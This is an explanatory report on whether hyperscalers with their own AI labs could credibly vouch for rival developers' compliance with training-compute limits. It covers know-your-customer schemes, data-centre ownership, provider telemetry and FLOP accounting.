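# Can cloud companies that build frontier AI vouch for their rivals' training runs?

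## What would it mean for a cloud company to vouch for a rival's training?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. Many rent at least some of this computing power from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and sell time on the machines inside. The main hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build frontier models or hold stakes in developers that do, so a developer may well be renting from a competitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing that its cloud providers are "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* cites an unnamed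 source who told Bloomberg that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, intends to buy AI chips from Google.

Suppose that rival developers agree to keep their training runs below a certain size, or to stop large runs for a while. Each could gain by cheating and would lose if the others cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the purpose of verification as assuring each party that the others are complying, so that complying doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A hyperscaler that hosts one of these developers knows a fair amount about how that developer used the chips. Could it tell the others what it knows, and should they believe it?

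The question became practical in 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Anthropic then delayed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic trains its models partly in Amazon's data centres and on Amazon's chips, so Amazon holds records that bear on whether Anthropic keeps a promise to delay training.

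### Training, chips and FLOP

Training produces a model. Software works through a very large amount of data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The longest and most expensive stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and smaller stages afterwards refine it. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Developers do both on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Each computer holds several accelerators, and fast network links join thousands of computers into a cluster that can work on a single job.

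A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. A limit on one does not limit the other. For example, a slow cluster can complete an enormous run given enough time.

A customer that rents infrastructure of this kind gets the machines rather than a ready-made model. It loads its own code and data and decides what to run. The provider maintains the building, power, network and hardware, and charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). The price is the same whether the chip is training a model or answering users' questions.

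### Three things called attestation

Here, an attestation is a cloud provider's formal statement to others about a customer's computing use. Its credibility depends on the provider's honesty and competence, and on what the provider stands to lose if the statement is false.

Computer engineers use the similar term "remote attestation" for a cryptographic proof, signed by a key inside a chip, of what hardware and software is running. It doesn't involve a company giving its word, but whoever relies on it has to trust the chip and its maker. In accounting, an "attestation engagement" is one in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on someone else's claim; "examination" is the less confusing name. In a single case, a provider might attest that a customer used a certain number of chip-hours, an accountant might examine that statement, and remote attestation might show that the provider's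 metering software was the version everyone had agreed on.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* uses "verification" to mean the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, which fits a cloud company vouching for its customer well enough. Much of the technical literature describes a different arrangement, in which a party has to prove claims about its own conduct. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, a "Prover" operates a cluster and has to satisfy a "Verifier" about how it uses that cluster. A cloud company that vouches for a customer is attesting to someone else's conduct, which it sees only from outside.

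### Developer A, provider P and rival B

Suppose developer A promises not to do any training run above 5×10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day quarter. A, the customer, rents 100,000 H100 chips from provider P, which has its own AI laboratory. Developer B, a rival, has made the same promise. At the end of the quarter, P issues a statement about A, and B, the relying developer, must decide whether to believe it.

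A has 216 million chip-hours over the quarter (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). For a single run to reach the limit, every chip would have to average about 6.4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole 90 days. Whether A could do that depends on the chip's top speed and how much of that speed A's software can use.

If B believes a false statement, it holds back while A pulls ahead. If B rejects a true one, it may needlessly abandon its own promise, and A will then have little reason to keep its side.

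### From bank clerk to witness

The idea that cloud companies should report on their customers comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the state. Brad Smith of Microsoft called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim (2023) then worked out a version for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their immediate worry was a gap in export controls rather than rivals' training runs. A Chinese military contractor that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet.

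Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would act once a customer's use approached a threshold set in total FLOP. It would identify the company and the people who ultimately own it, ask in general terms what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP, so they would not have to read anyone's code. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They acknowledged that a customer's stated purpose is hard to check.

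Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the provider a larger part, with four capacities:

- As a *securer*, it protects models and data against theft.
- As a *record keeper*, it retains information about who used how much computing, most of which it collects anyway.
- As a *verifier*, it actively checks a customer's identity and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared.
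- As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

P's statement about A would draw on record keeping and verification. It would involve little enforcement, because B has no authority to have A switched off.

In both proposals the provider reports to a government. The main case study in Heim and colleagues is the 2023 US executive order. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations (a fifth of A's limit), and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement, in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run and the provider checks the notice before releasing the chips.

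Much of this stops working when a competitor takes the government's place. A regulator can license a provider, inspect it and fine it for false reports, and banking history suggests the fines matter. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports. B cannot fine anyone and has, at most, the remedies a contract gives it.

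Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect customers' privacy, providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A regulator that can send inspectors may take silence as tolerably good news, but B would be foolish to. B needs a positive statement every quarter that A stayed within the limit, which is a much stronger claim than "we noticed nothing wrong".

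A developer might tolerate a government office knowing how much computing it uses and when, but A would want to hide this from B in particular. A therefore has to trust P to tell B enough and no more, while B has to trust P to tell the truth, even though P's own laboratory competes with both of them. Heim and colleagues feared that a provider with close financial ties to a developer would join it in false reporting, because both profit from rapid progress. That concern also applies to P and A. The regulatory proposals had less reason to consider the opposite conflict of interest, in which a provider wants its customer to fail.

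### What P could say about A, from easiest to hardest

P can easily confirm that A is its customer. Nobody rents 100,000 chips anonymously, since orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, as Egan and Heim point out. It is harder for P to confirm that none of its other customers is A under another name. Heim and colleagues think identity checks are likely feasible if they are rigorous enough, but note that customers can falsify much of the information they supply.

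P assigned the chips and sent the invoices, so it knows that A had 100,000 H100s for 90 days and how the network connected them. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find such records very difficult or impossible to alter. This protects B against tampering by A, but not by P, which keeps the records.

**An upper bound on computation.** Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and by the time A had them gives the most that A could have computed. P doesn't need to know what A was running, because no single job can exceed this total. If the total is below 5×10²⁶ FLOP, A kept its promise on P's machines. However, Heim and colleagues' method for a theoretical estimate also multiplies by an assumed average utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually achieve. This gives a better estimate of what A computed but a less reliable upper bound, because A may have used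 the chips more fully than P assumed. If P assumes that A reached a third of top speed and A in fact reached half, P's figure is a third too low.

If the ceiling is above the limit, P's figure cannot show whether A kept its promise. Suppose the ceiling is 6×10²⁶ FLOP (an invented figure, like the rest). Egan and Heim remark that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the training run itself takes, because of experiments and false starts. An honest A that used the full 6×10²⁶ FLOP would then have made a run of perhaps 1.5 to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, well within its promise. A dishonest A could have broken its promise by putting all 6×10²⁶ FLOP into one run, and P's figure would be the same.

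**What kind of work it was.** To tell these cases apart, P has to know what the chips were doing, which a total does not show. Anthropic says in its filing, quoted by Mint, that it manages its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" and sends work to whichever chips suit it best. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. An invoice for chip-hours would not show that division. The machines also keep working when a developer pauses. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller research runs continue during its six-week delay.

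Heim and colleagues consider it likely feasible to recognise large-scale pre-training and inference from the way the hardware behaves. But this is a judgement from patterns, and a customer can try to spoil the patterns, at some cost in efficiency. (Researchers have begun to test detectors on training jobs disguised as other work, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).)

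P normally cannot say **which model, code or data** A used. Providers do not look at customers' code and data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law, and Heim and colleagues found no way to verify such details from outside. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, might one day let A prove selected facts without revealing the rest. The proof would then come from A and its chips, so Heim and colleagues call the customer the "attester", and P's statement would matter much less.

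A promised only to limit the size of its runs, so whether B needs this last kind of knowledge depends on what counts as a run. Suppose A trains a model with 4×10²⁶ FLOP, saves it, and resumes training the following week for another 2×10²⁶. B can't determine from chip-hours or the pattern of work whether this was one run or two without knowing that it was the same model. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which a developer trains a model in successive parts with different providers or accounts, and they advise providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. P could infer from a high rate that A was working at a suspicious scale, but not whether the work counted as one run or two.

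### Proving that something did not happen

A has promised not to do a certain training run, and P cannot show directly that a run did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two main ways around this: show that the hardware could not have done the forbidden run, or show that a large enough share of the chip-hours went to something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter version of the second, in which the developer accounts for every job and the jobs must add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

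In the example, P may need to account for only a small part of the cluster's use. If the whole cluster could do at most 6×10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter, a run at the limit would use five sixths of that capacity. P therefore has to show that a little more than one sixth of the chip-hours, or about 36 million out of 216 million, went to other work. The remaining chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden run, so P can leave them unexplained. If A rents more chips or faster ones, the cluster's maximum rises and P must explain a larger share. With a maximum of 10²⁷ FLOP, that share would be half.

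This arithmetic covers only the chips that A rents from P. The stricter method refers to the full capacity of the developer's data centres, which P does not know. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also leaves undeclared computing out of its scope. P could honestly and accurately account for every hour in its own data centres while A did the forbidden run on a cluster rented from someone else.

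## How much frontier training runs where a hyperscaler can see it?

A cloud provider can only vouch for machines it owns or runs. In late 2026, Anthropic does much of its computing in Amazon's data centres, and OpenAI relies heavily on Microsoft and Oracle. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the company behind the Grok models) have very large data centres of their own. Developers publish far more about how many chips they have ordered than about where they train, so the best available starting point is who owns the chips.

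### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It gives each site's size in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and in megawatts (MW) of power for the computing equipment. The November sizes in the table, except River Bend's, are from Epoch AI's database, and the May sizes are from its record of how the sites have grown. The Wisconsin plan is from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Google's promise to Anthropic is from Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). The River Bend information is from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of Financial Times reporting. Where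 Epoch AI names an owner but no operator, the owner is assumed to run the site.

| Developer | Site or supplier | Chip owner | Operator | Size and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Oracle (assumed) | 1,019,000 H100e, 824 MW (Nov 2026) | Operating |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft (assumed) | 769,000 H100e, 636 MW (Nov 2026) | Operating; each user's share unknown |
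| OpenAI, Microsoft | Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft (assumed) | 450,000 H100e (May 2026) | Partly operating; 2,263 MW planned by 2028 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | 818,000 H100e, 1,037 MW (Nov 2026) | Operating |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU chips | Google | Google | Over 1,000 MW by 2026 (announced Oct 2025) | Sites and amount now running unknown |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 280,000 H100e (May 2026) | Operating |
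| Anthropic | River Bend, Louisiana | An investment vehicle, which leases the chips to Anthropic | Unclear | 245 MW (Nov 2026) | Under construction, due 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Pryor, Oklahoma, and more than a dozen other sites | Google | Google | 310,000 H100e at Pryor (May 2026) | Operating; sites used for training unknown |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 H100e, 676 MW (Nov 2026) | Operating |
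| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 H100e, 1,246 MW (Nov 2026) | Operating; Anthropic and Cursor also use it |

The five largest sites that Epoch AI knows of are Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. Together they have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents, of which Amazon and Microsoft own about a third. Google has no site in the top five because it spreads its chips over many locations.

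These figures are rough. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They also go out of date quickly. The ranking of 6 November, for example, gave Colossus 2 only 946 MW. The tracked sites held about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, although Epoch AI looked hardest for the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it can be unclear who owns or uses a site.

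Even a perfect list of chips would show only where a developer could train, but a few statements indicate where training takes place. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October 2025, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner", according to Observer. *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus that each include several campuses and mix AI with ordinary cloud work. It cites an estimate that the Columbus sites exceed 1,000 MW, about half of it for AI. Meta converted Prometheus from a conventional data centre in early 2025 to support frontier AI, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), but that could mean training, inference or both. For OpenAI and for Microsoft's own models,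 the table gives the size of each site but not the share used for training.

### Five arrangements and who holds the logs

Whoever runs a machine, or the software on it, normally keeps its logs, so a provider's records differ greatly depending on how the developer gets its chips.

In a shared cloud, the provider assigns some of its machines to each customer, often as virtual machines (software that makes part of a computer behave like a separate one). The provider logs who had which chips and for how long, network traffic, and the condition of the hardware. The customer keeps the logs of the training job itself. Anthropic began as this kind of customer. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in it in 2023, and it spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

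A dedicated cluster reserves a large group of linked chips for one customer. When the provider runs the cluster, it can keep the same kinds of logs as in a shared cloud, without having to separate one customer's activity from another's. Amazon's Project Rainier is the clearest example. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* reports that Amazon's cloud division switched on nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic in late 2025.

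Bare-metal rental gives the customer whole computers without the provider's virtual-machine software. The customer installs its own operating system and scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips, so it holds the scheduler's logs. The provider still knows how many machines it supplied and can usually measure their power, temperature and faults. OpenAI may use the Abilene data center this way. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user, which would fit, but it doesn't record whose software manages the machines.

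A developer can also put its own hardware in a leased building. The landlord supplies space, electricity and cooling, and may know little more than how much power the tenant draws, while the tenant has the chip and network logs. SpaceXAI has a small installation of this kind in Atlanta, at a site named after QTS, a company that leases out data-centre space. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s there in February 2025, with SpaceXAI as owner and user.

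When a developer wholly owns a site, it holds all the logs of what the chips did. Meta, for example, owns Prometheus and is its only listed user. An electricity supplier could report how much power the site used and a chip seller could report how many chips it delivered, but neither would have those logs.

A contract's name doesn't show which arrangement applies. SpaceX calls its agreements with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements", but its AI business is a rival developer with spare chips. Anthropic's newest programme, Anthropic Direct, is also hard to classify. In June 2026 CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* reported a plan for Anthropic to lease and manage its own data centres. UA.News' later *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* says partners provide the property, the power and the operation of the data centre,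 and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. "Operation" could mean maintaining the cooling or administering every server. B would need to know which to judge whether a partner's statement was worth having.

### Is frontier training leaving the cloud?

Some frontier training no longer runs on shared cloud machines, but that alone does little to reduce what a hyperscaler can see. Amazon can learn at least as much about Anthropic from a cluster it reserves for Anthropic as from machines Anthropic shares with thousands of other customers. A hyperscaler can no longer see the training when developers move it to another company's machines or their own.

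OpenAI is moving to other companies. In late May 2026 Epoch AI's list showed about 1.18 million H100-equivalents at four Microsoft sites that OpenAI used, three of them jointly with Microsoft. Abilene had 510,000. By November Abilene had doubled, to more than a million. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Observer, and further Stargate sites are in preparation. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of several of these, including one in New Mexico with a planned 1,750 MW, and names SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 as the owners of others. Stargate is usually described as OpenAI's own infrastructure, but on Epoch AI's record OpenAI is the user and someone else owns the chips. An outside company would therefore still have records to report, though Microsoft would see a smaller share of OpenAI's work. (Oracle has no frontier laboratory, which could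 make it a different kind of witness.)

The Indian Express puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045. Contracts with Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) make up $276.2 billion of that, a little under a third. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a shift in Anthropic's draft filing from relying only on clouds towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly.

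Spending is a poor measure of computing power, though, because the contracts cover different things. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος cites an estimate that 1,000 MW of SpaceX's capacity costs about $30 billion a year, including buildings and electricity. Leasing the same amount of chips directly costs about $7 billion a year, but Anthropic then has to house and power them.

Anthropic has arranged to lease chips that will draw about 4,500 MW, nearly all of them through Broadcom or an investment vehicle Broadcom supports. Its agreement with Amazon, its largest cloud supplier, covers up to 5,000 MW, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If both are delivered in full, Anthropic will lease nearly as much capacity directly as it gets from Amazon.

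Most of this is still to come. River Bend, one of about a dozen sites under construction for Anthropic, is due to open in 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Downing reports that some of the Broadcom chips came into use in 2026. Part of Lake Mariner, a site in New York, also came into use that year. Epoch AI lists the site under Fluidstack, with which Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme of custom-built data centres.

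In early June 2026, Epoch AI listed about 1.07 million H100-equivalents at three Amazon sites where Anthropic was the only user. It listed about 390,000 at Colossus 1 and Lake Mariner combined, and Anthropic shared Lake Mariner with G42. These totals omit the chips Anthropic rents from Google and its share of Colossus 2, but they suggest that Amazon could still see a large part of Anthropic's computing in mid-2026.

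Meta and SpaceXAI are barely relevant to the claim that training is leaving hyperscalers, because no hyperscaler ever controlled their largest sites. Those sites are growing fast, and Meta plans another, Hyperion, with 1,632 MW by 2028. Like P, SpaceXAI now supplies a competitor. It trains Grok and rents chips to Anthropic from the same site.

Chips that serve users matter less to an agreement on training, but few sources separate them from chips used for training. Downing's analysis of Anthropic's filing gives the best figures. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use of its models. Internal use includes inference, such as staff using Claude to write code, so these figures do not show how much went to training alone. The filing does not break down either share by supplier.

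Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that the company would use its Colossus capacity for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). If that is still so, leaving SpaceXAI out of a reporting scheme would matter less than the size of the contract suggests. But Brown described a plan, and Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, so it could train on Colossus later. It could also serve its users from Colossus, freeing Amazon's chips for training. A provider that reported only on "training sites" would miss such a change.

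On this evidence, some frontier training still runs where hyperscalers can see it in 2026, so the claim that it is escaping their oversight is too strong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new contracts do broadly move in that direction. An agreement that relied only on Google, Microsoft and Amazon would start with partial coverage of both developers and would probably lose some of it in 2027 and 2028.

### Customers with several suppliers

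Suppose A rents one cluster from each of three providers, and each cluster could do at most 3×10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter. Each provider can truthfully report that A could not have exceeded its promised limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on that provider's machines. But the three clusters together could do 9×10²⁶, so A could have broken its promise by splitting one run among them. B needs the combined figure, which no provider can calculate alone.

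The obvious way to divide a run is data parallelism. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the clusters exchange updates to keep the copies alike. Normally they must do this very often, which requires fast links, but newer methods let them do it much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the copies only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice the traffic to outside addresses, but it would struggle to recognise a divided run unless the other providers shared their records. Seferis and Fist (2025) propose ways to prevent this kind of evasion.

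It is uncertain whether the method would work for a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports successful runs across continents, but only for models of up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which are small by frontier standards. It also repeats a warning that these methods may not keep up with the frontier. But a company that can afford several giant clusters could pay for much faster links between them than the public internet offers.

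Adding up the compute that all of A's suppliers provided could guard against split runs without detecting them. If the maximum total is below the limit, it doesn't matter how A divided its work. For real clusters, though, that maximum will usually be far too high. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that rate, New Carlisle alone could do about 6.4×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, almost thirteen times A's limit. Amazon would have to show that about 92% of the chip-hours went to other work before the remainder became too small for a forbidden run.

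If A has several suppliers, the agreement would also have to set one allowance for unexplained computing across A's entire supply and divide it among the providers. A provider whose cluster could do 6×10²⁶ FLOP can leave up to 5×10²⁶ unexplained if it is A's only supplier. If three such providers each left that much unexplained, A would have 15×10²⁶ FLOP to hide a run in.

This requires a common unit, since an hour on a Trainium2 chip is not equivalent to an hour on an H100 or a TPU. It also requires someone to add up the figures. Amazon and Google are unlikely to want each other to see their sales to Anthropic, so the natural choice is an independent body that publishes only the total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer do the conversion itself. The developer would log all the computing it uses, convert the hours on different chips into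 a common unit and publish how it divided them among types of work, and an outside auditor would check the result.

Providers' statements could help such an auditor. If A's log listed 200 million chip-hours from P and P's records listed 216 million, A would have to explain the difference. But if A left a supplier out of its log and that supplier gave the auditor no statement, the auditor would find no mismatch. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the evasions that worry them most, and they recommend that the company state explicitly that it uses none.

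Public documents are a weak check on that statement. Cape Fear Advisors found that the debts of one vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic were spread across four other companies' filings. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its filings to the US securities regulator.

Direct leasing makes it even harder to decide who should report. At River Bend, Hut 8 is developing the site, and the investment vehicle has agreed to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom helped finance the chips, and Google guarantees the leases on the buildings that house them. Any of these companies could confirm that the site exists, and some could confirm roughly how many chips it has, but none of them necessarily has logs of how Anthropic uses the chips.

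### A hyperscaler's own laboratory

Reports from every outside supplier would still not cover Google's own training. Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models and, according to Epoch AI's list, uses chips in Google's own data centres. If Google promised to limit its runs and then stated that Gemini's training had stayed within the limit, it would be vouching for itself. The same would apply to Meta, to SpaceXAI and to Microsoft's own models. Of the six developers in the table, only OpenAI and Anthropic have outside suppliers at the sites listed.

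Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They count a company that supplies computing to its own AI laboratory as a provider, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. That would help a regulator that can demand and inspect records, but for B it only means that Google has to report on itself.

In an agreement between Google and Anthropic, Google would already have some records of Anthropic's computing, because it supplies part of that computing, but Anthropic would have no such records for Gemini. Google could use its own logs to find signs that Anthropic was cheating, while Anthropic would have to rely on Google's word or on evidence from another source.

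Training is also harder to attribute at sites that a hyperscaler or rival developer shares with its customers. Microsoft and OpenAI both use Fairwater Atlanta, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. An outsider who knew a site's total computing power would still not know how much each company used, and the owner could understate its own training by attributing some of it to a customer. The division can also change. SpaceX notes in its filing that it may take back rented capacity for its own projects, and either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice.

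Anthropic knows how many chips it received and paid for at Colossus 2, so it could contradict SpaceXAI if SpaceXAI claimed to have supplied more. That would help B establish how many chips SpaceXAI kept, provided B also had a reliable figure for the whole site. Meta is the only listed user of Prometheus, so no customer could contradict Meta's figures there.

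## What does a provider learn from running a customer's cluster?

When A trains on P's machines, P builds up records without anyone asking for them, because it has to bill A, find broken hardware and keep the cluster running. Heim and colleagues sort what a provider could record into five categories, and the table applies them to A and P. (A node is a single computer in the cluster, usually with several accelerators.)

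| Category | What it includes | Does P already collect it? | Could A alter it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, addresses, payment details, where and when staff log in | Yes | Yes, A could falsify much of it | Who is renting |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, how they connect, hours rented | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | The most that A could have computed |
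| Cluster-level measurements | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and which worked together |
| Node-level measurements | How heavily each chip uses its processing cores and memory | Some providers do | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed | How much A computed, with clues to the kind of work |
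| Code and data | Programs, training data, model settings | No | Unclear; it depends on how A would disclose them | What A was actually doing |

A can give P a false address. It can't reach P's power meters, but it can change their readings by running different software, for example by adding pointless calculations. That might disguise the kind of work A is doing, but it doesn't help hide the amount, because the extra calculations raise the readings. To lower them, A has to compute less or get more computation out of each watt. P's physical measurements are therefore better evidence of how much A computed than of what it was computing.

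Heim and colleagues based these findings partly on six interviews with large and small commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. According to the interviews, providers often already collect cluster-level and node-level measurements and use them to understand customers' work and improve their own services. Heim and colleagues also drew on the privacy policies of six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud division), and on research in which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba analysed such data. Six interviews is a small sample, and they are now more than two and a half years old. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated the conclusion in April 2026, but cited earlier work for it.

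### What today's monitoring tools record

Cloud companies publish manuals on how customers can monitor the machines they rent. These manuals give a rough idea of what a provider can record, though it may also take measurements it doesn't disclose.

B should care most about where a measurement comes from. In their *GCE GPU monitoring guide* for Google Cloud, abhijithmp and Ketkar separate "out-of-band" measurements, which Google's own infrastructure collects, from "in-band" ones, which come from a program inside the customer's operating system. A has no obvious way to interfere with out-of-band measurements, but it may well be able to interfere with in-band ones because it controls that operating system.

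Google's out-of-band measurements cover the health of each machine and the error rates on the links between chips. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* also lists each GPU's power consumption in watts and total busy time. (A GPU is the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes.) Google offers these measurements only on its newer GPU machines, and only when the customer has reserved them. They would be available for a dedicated cluster like A's, but not for spare capacity that a customer picks up without a reservation.

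Google also collects data by default on how GPUs communicate during a job. It uses this to find "stragglers", machines that have slowed down and are holding up all the others. The same data would help P see which of A's machines were working on the same job. But the collection relies on an add-on to the communication software that the job uses, so a customer that runs its own software might be able to remove the add-on.

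AWS collects less by default. According to AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances*, its basic rental service reports processor use, disk activity and network traffic every five minutes, or every minute if the customer turns on detailed monitoring. For some machine types, it also reports the accelerators' power draw as a percentage of their maximum. These averages are enough to total a quarter's use, but they obscure changes that last only a few seconds.

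To get more detail, someone has to set up a monitoring program on the server itself, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. The program reports how busy each GPU is, how much memory it uses and how much power it draws. The instructions cover Nvidia's chips, so they don't show what Amazon can measure on the Trainium chips it supplies to Anthropic.

Oracle supplies the computing capacity that OpenAI uses at Abilene. Its *High Performance Computing Metrics* lists power draw, memory use, temperature and memory errors for each GPU.

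The manuals broadly support Heim and colleagues on power and network traffic. Node-level measurements are less certain, because many of them depend on software that the customer installs or could remove. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that readings from NVML, Nvidia's software for reading a chip's own sensors, "can be spoofed or replayed". *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify the GPUs themselves. If P's figures come from inside A's operating system, P is partly repeating what A reports about itself.

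### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a customer used, whatever it was for. Heim and colleagues describe a theoretical method, which starts from what the hardware could have done, and an empirical method, which starts from measurements of what it did.

For the theoretical method, P needs to know a chip's peak speed. An H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989×10¹² FLOP/s. A had 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

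100,000 × 989×10¹² FLOP/s × 7,776,000 s ≈ 7.7×10²⁶ FLOP

This is the most A's cluster could have computed in the quarter at that precision, and it replaces the invented figure of 6×10²⁶ used earlier. It is well above the 5×10²⁶ FLOP that A promised not to exceed in a single run. But no developer gets near the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If A averaged 35% of the peak, it computed about 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP in the whole quarter, so no run within the quarter could have broken the promise.

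P can't tell from its invoices whether A averaged 35% or 70%. A would have to average about 65% to reach the limit, and B may think that unlikely. (Heim and colleagues assume 34% in their own example.) But B would be guessing how good A's engineers are, and P has no billing record to confirm the guess.

Invoices may not even show whether the chips were running. Providers can bill by the second for machines rented on demand, but a customer that reserves machines pays for them over days or months. If Amazon bills Anthropic for reserved capacity, Anthropic's six-week delay would not change the invoice, even if all the chips meant for the delayed training sat idle.

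If P can measure the operations that A's chips performed, and finds that they averaged 35% of the peak, P can tell B that A did at most 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP of work of any kind. This shows that A stayed under the limit without anyone having to know what the work was. The measurement needn't be very accurate, because the true figure would have to be almost twice what P measured for A to have reached the limit.

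P can also handle missing data by counting any chip without readings as running at its peak. If the measured chips averaged 35% of peak, P could lose the readings for about 46% of A's chip-hours before the total reached 5×10²⁶. P would have to keep the readings for the whole quarter.

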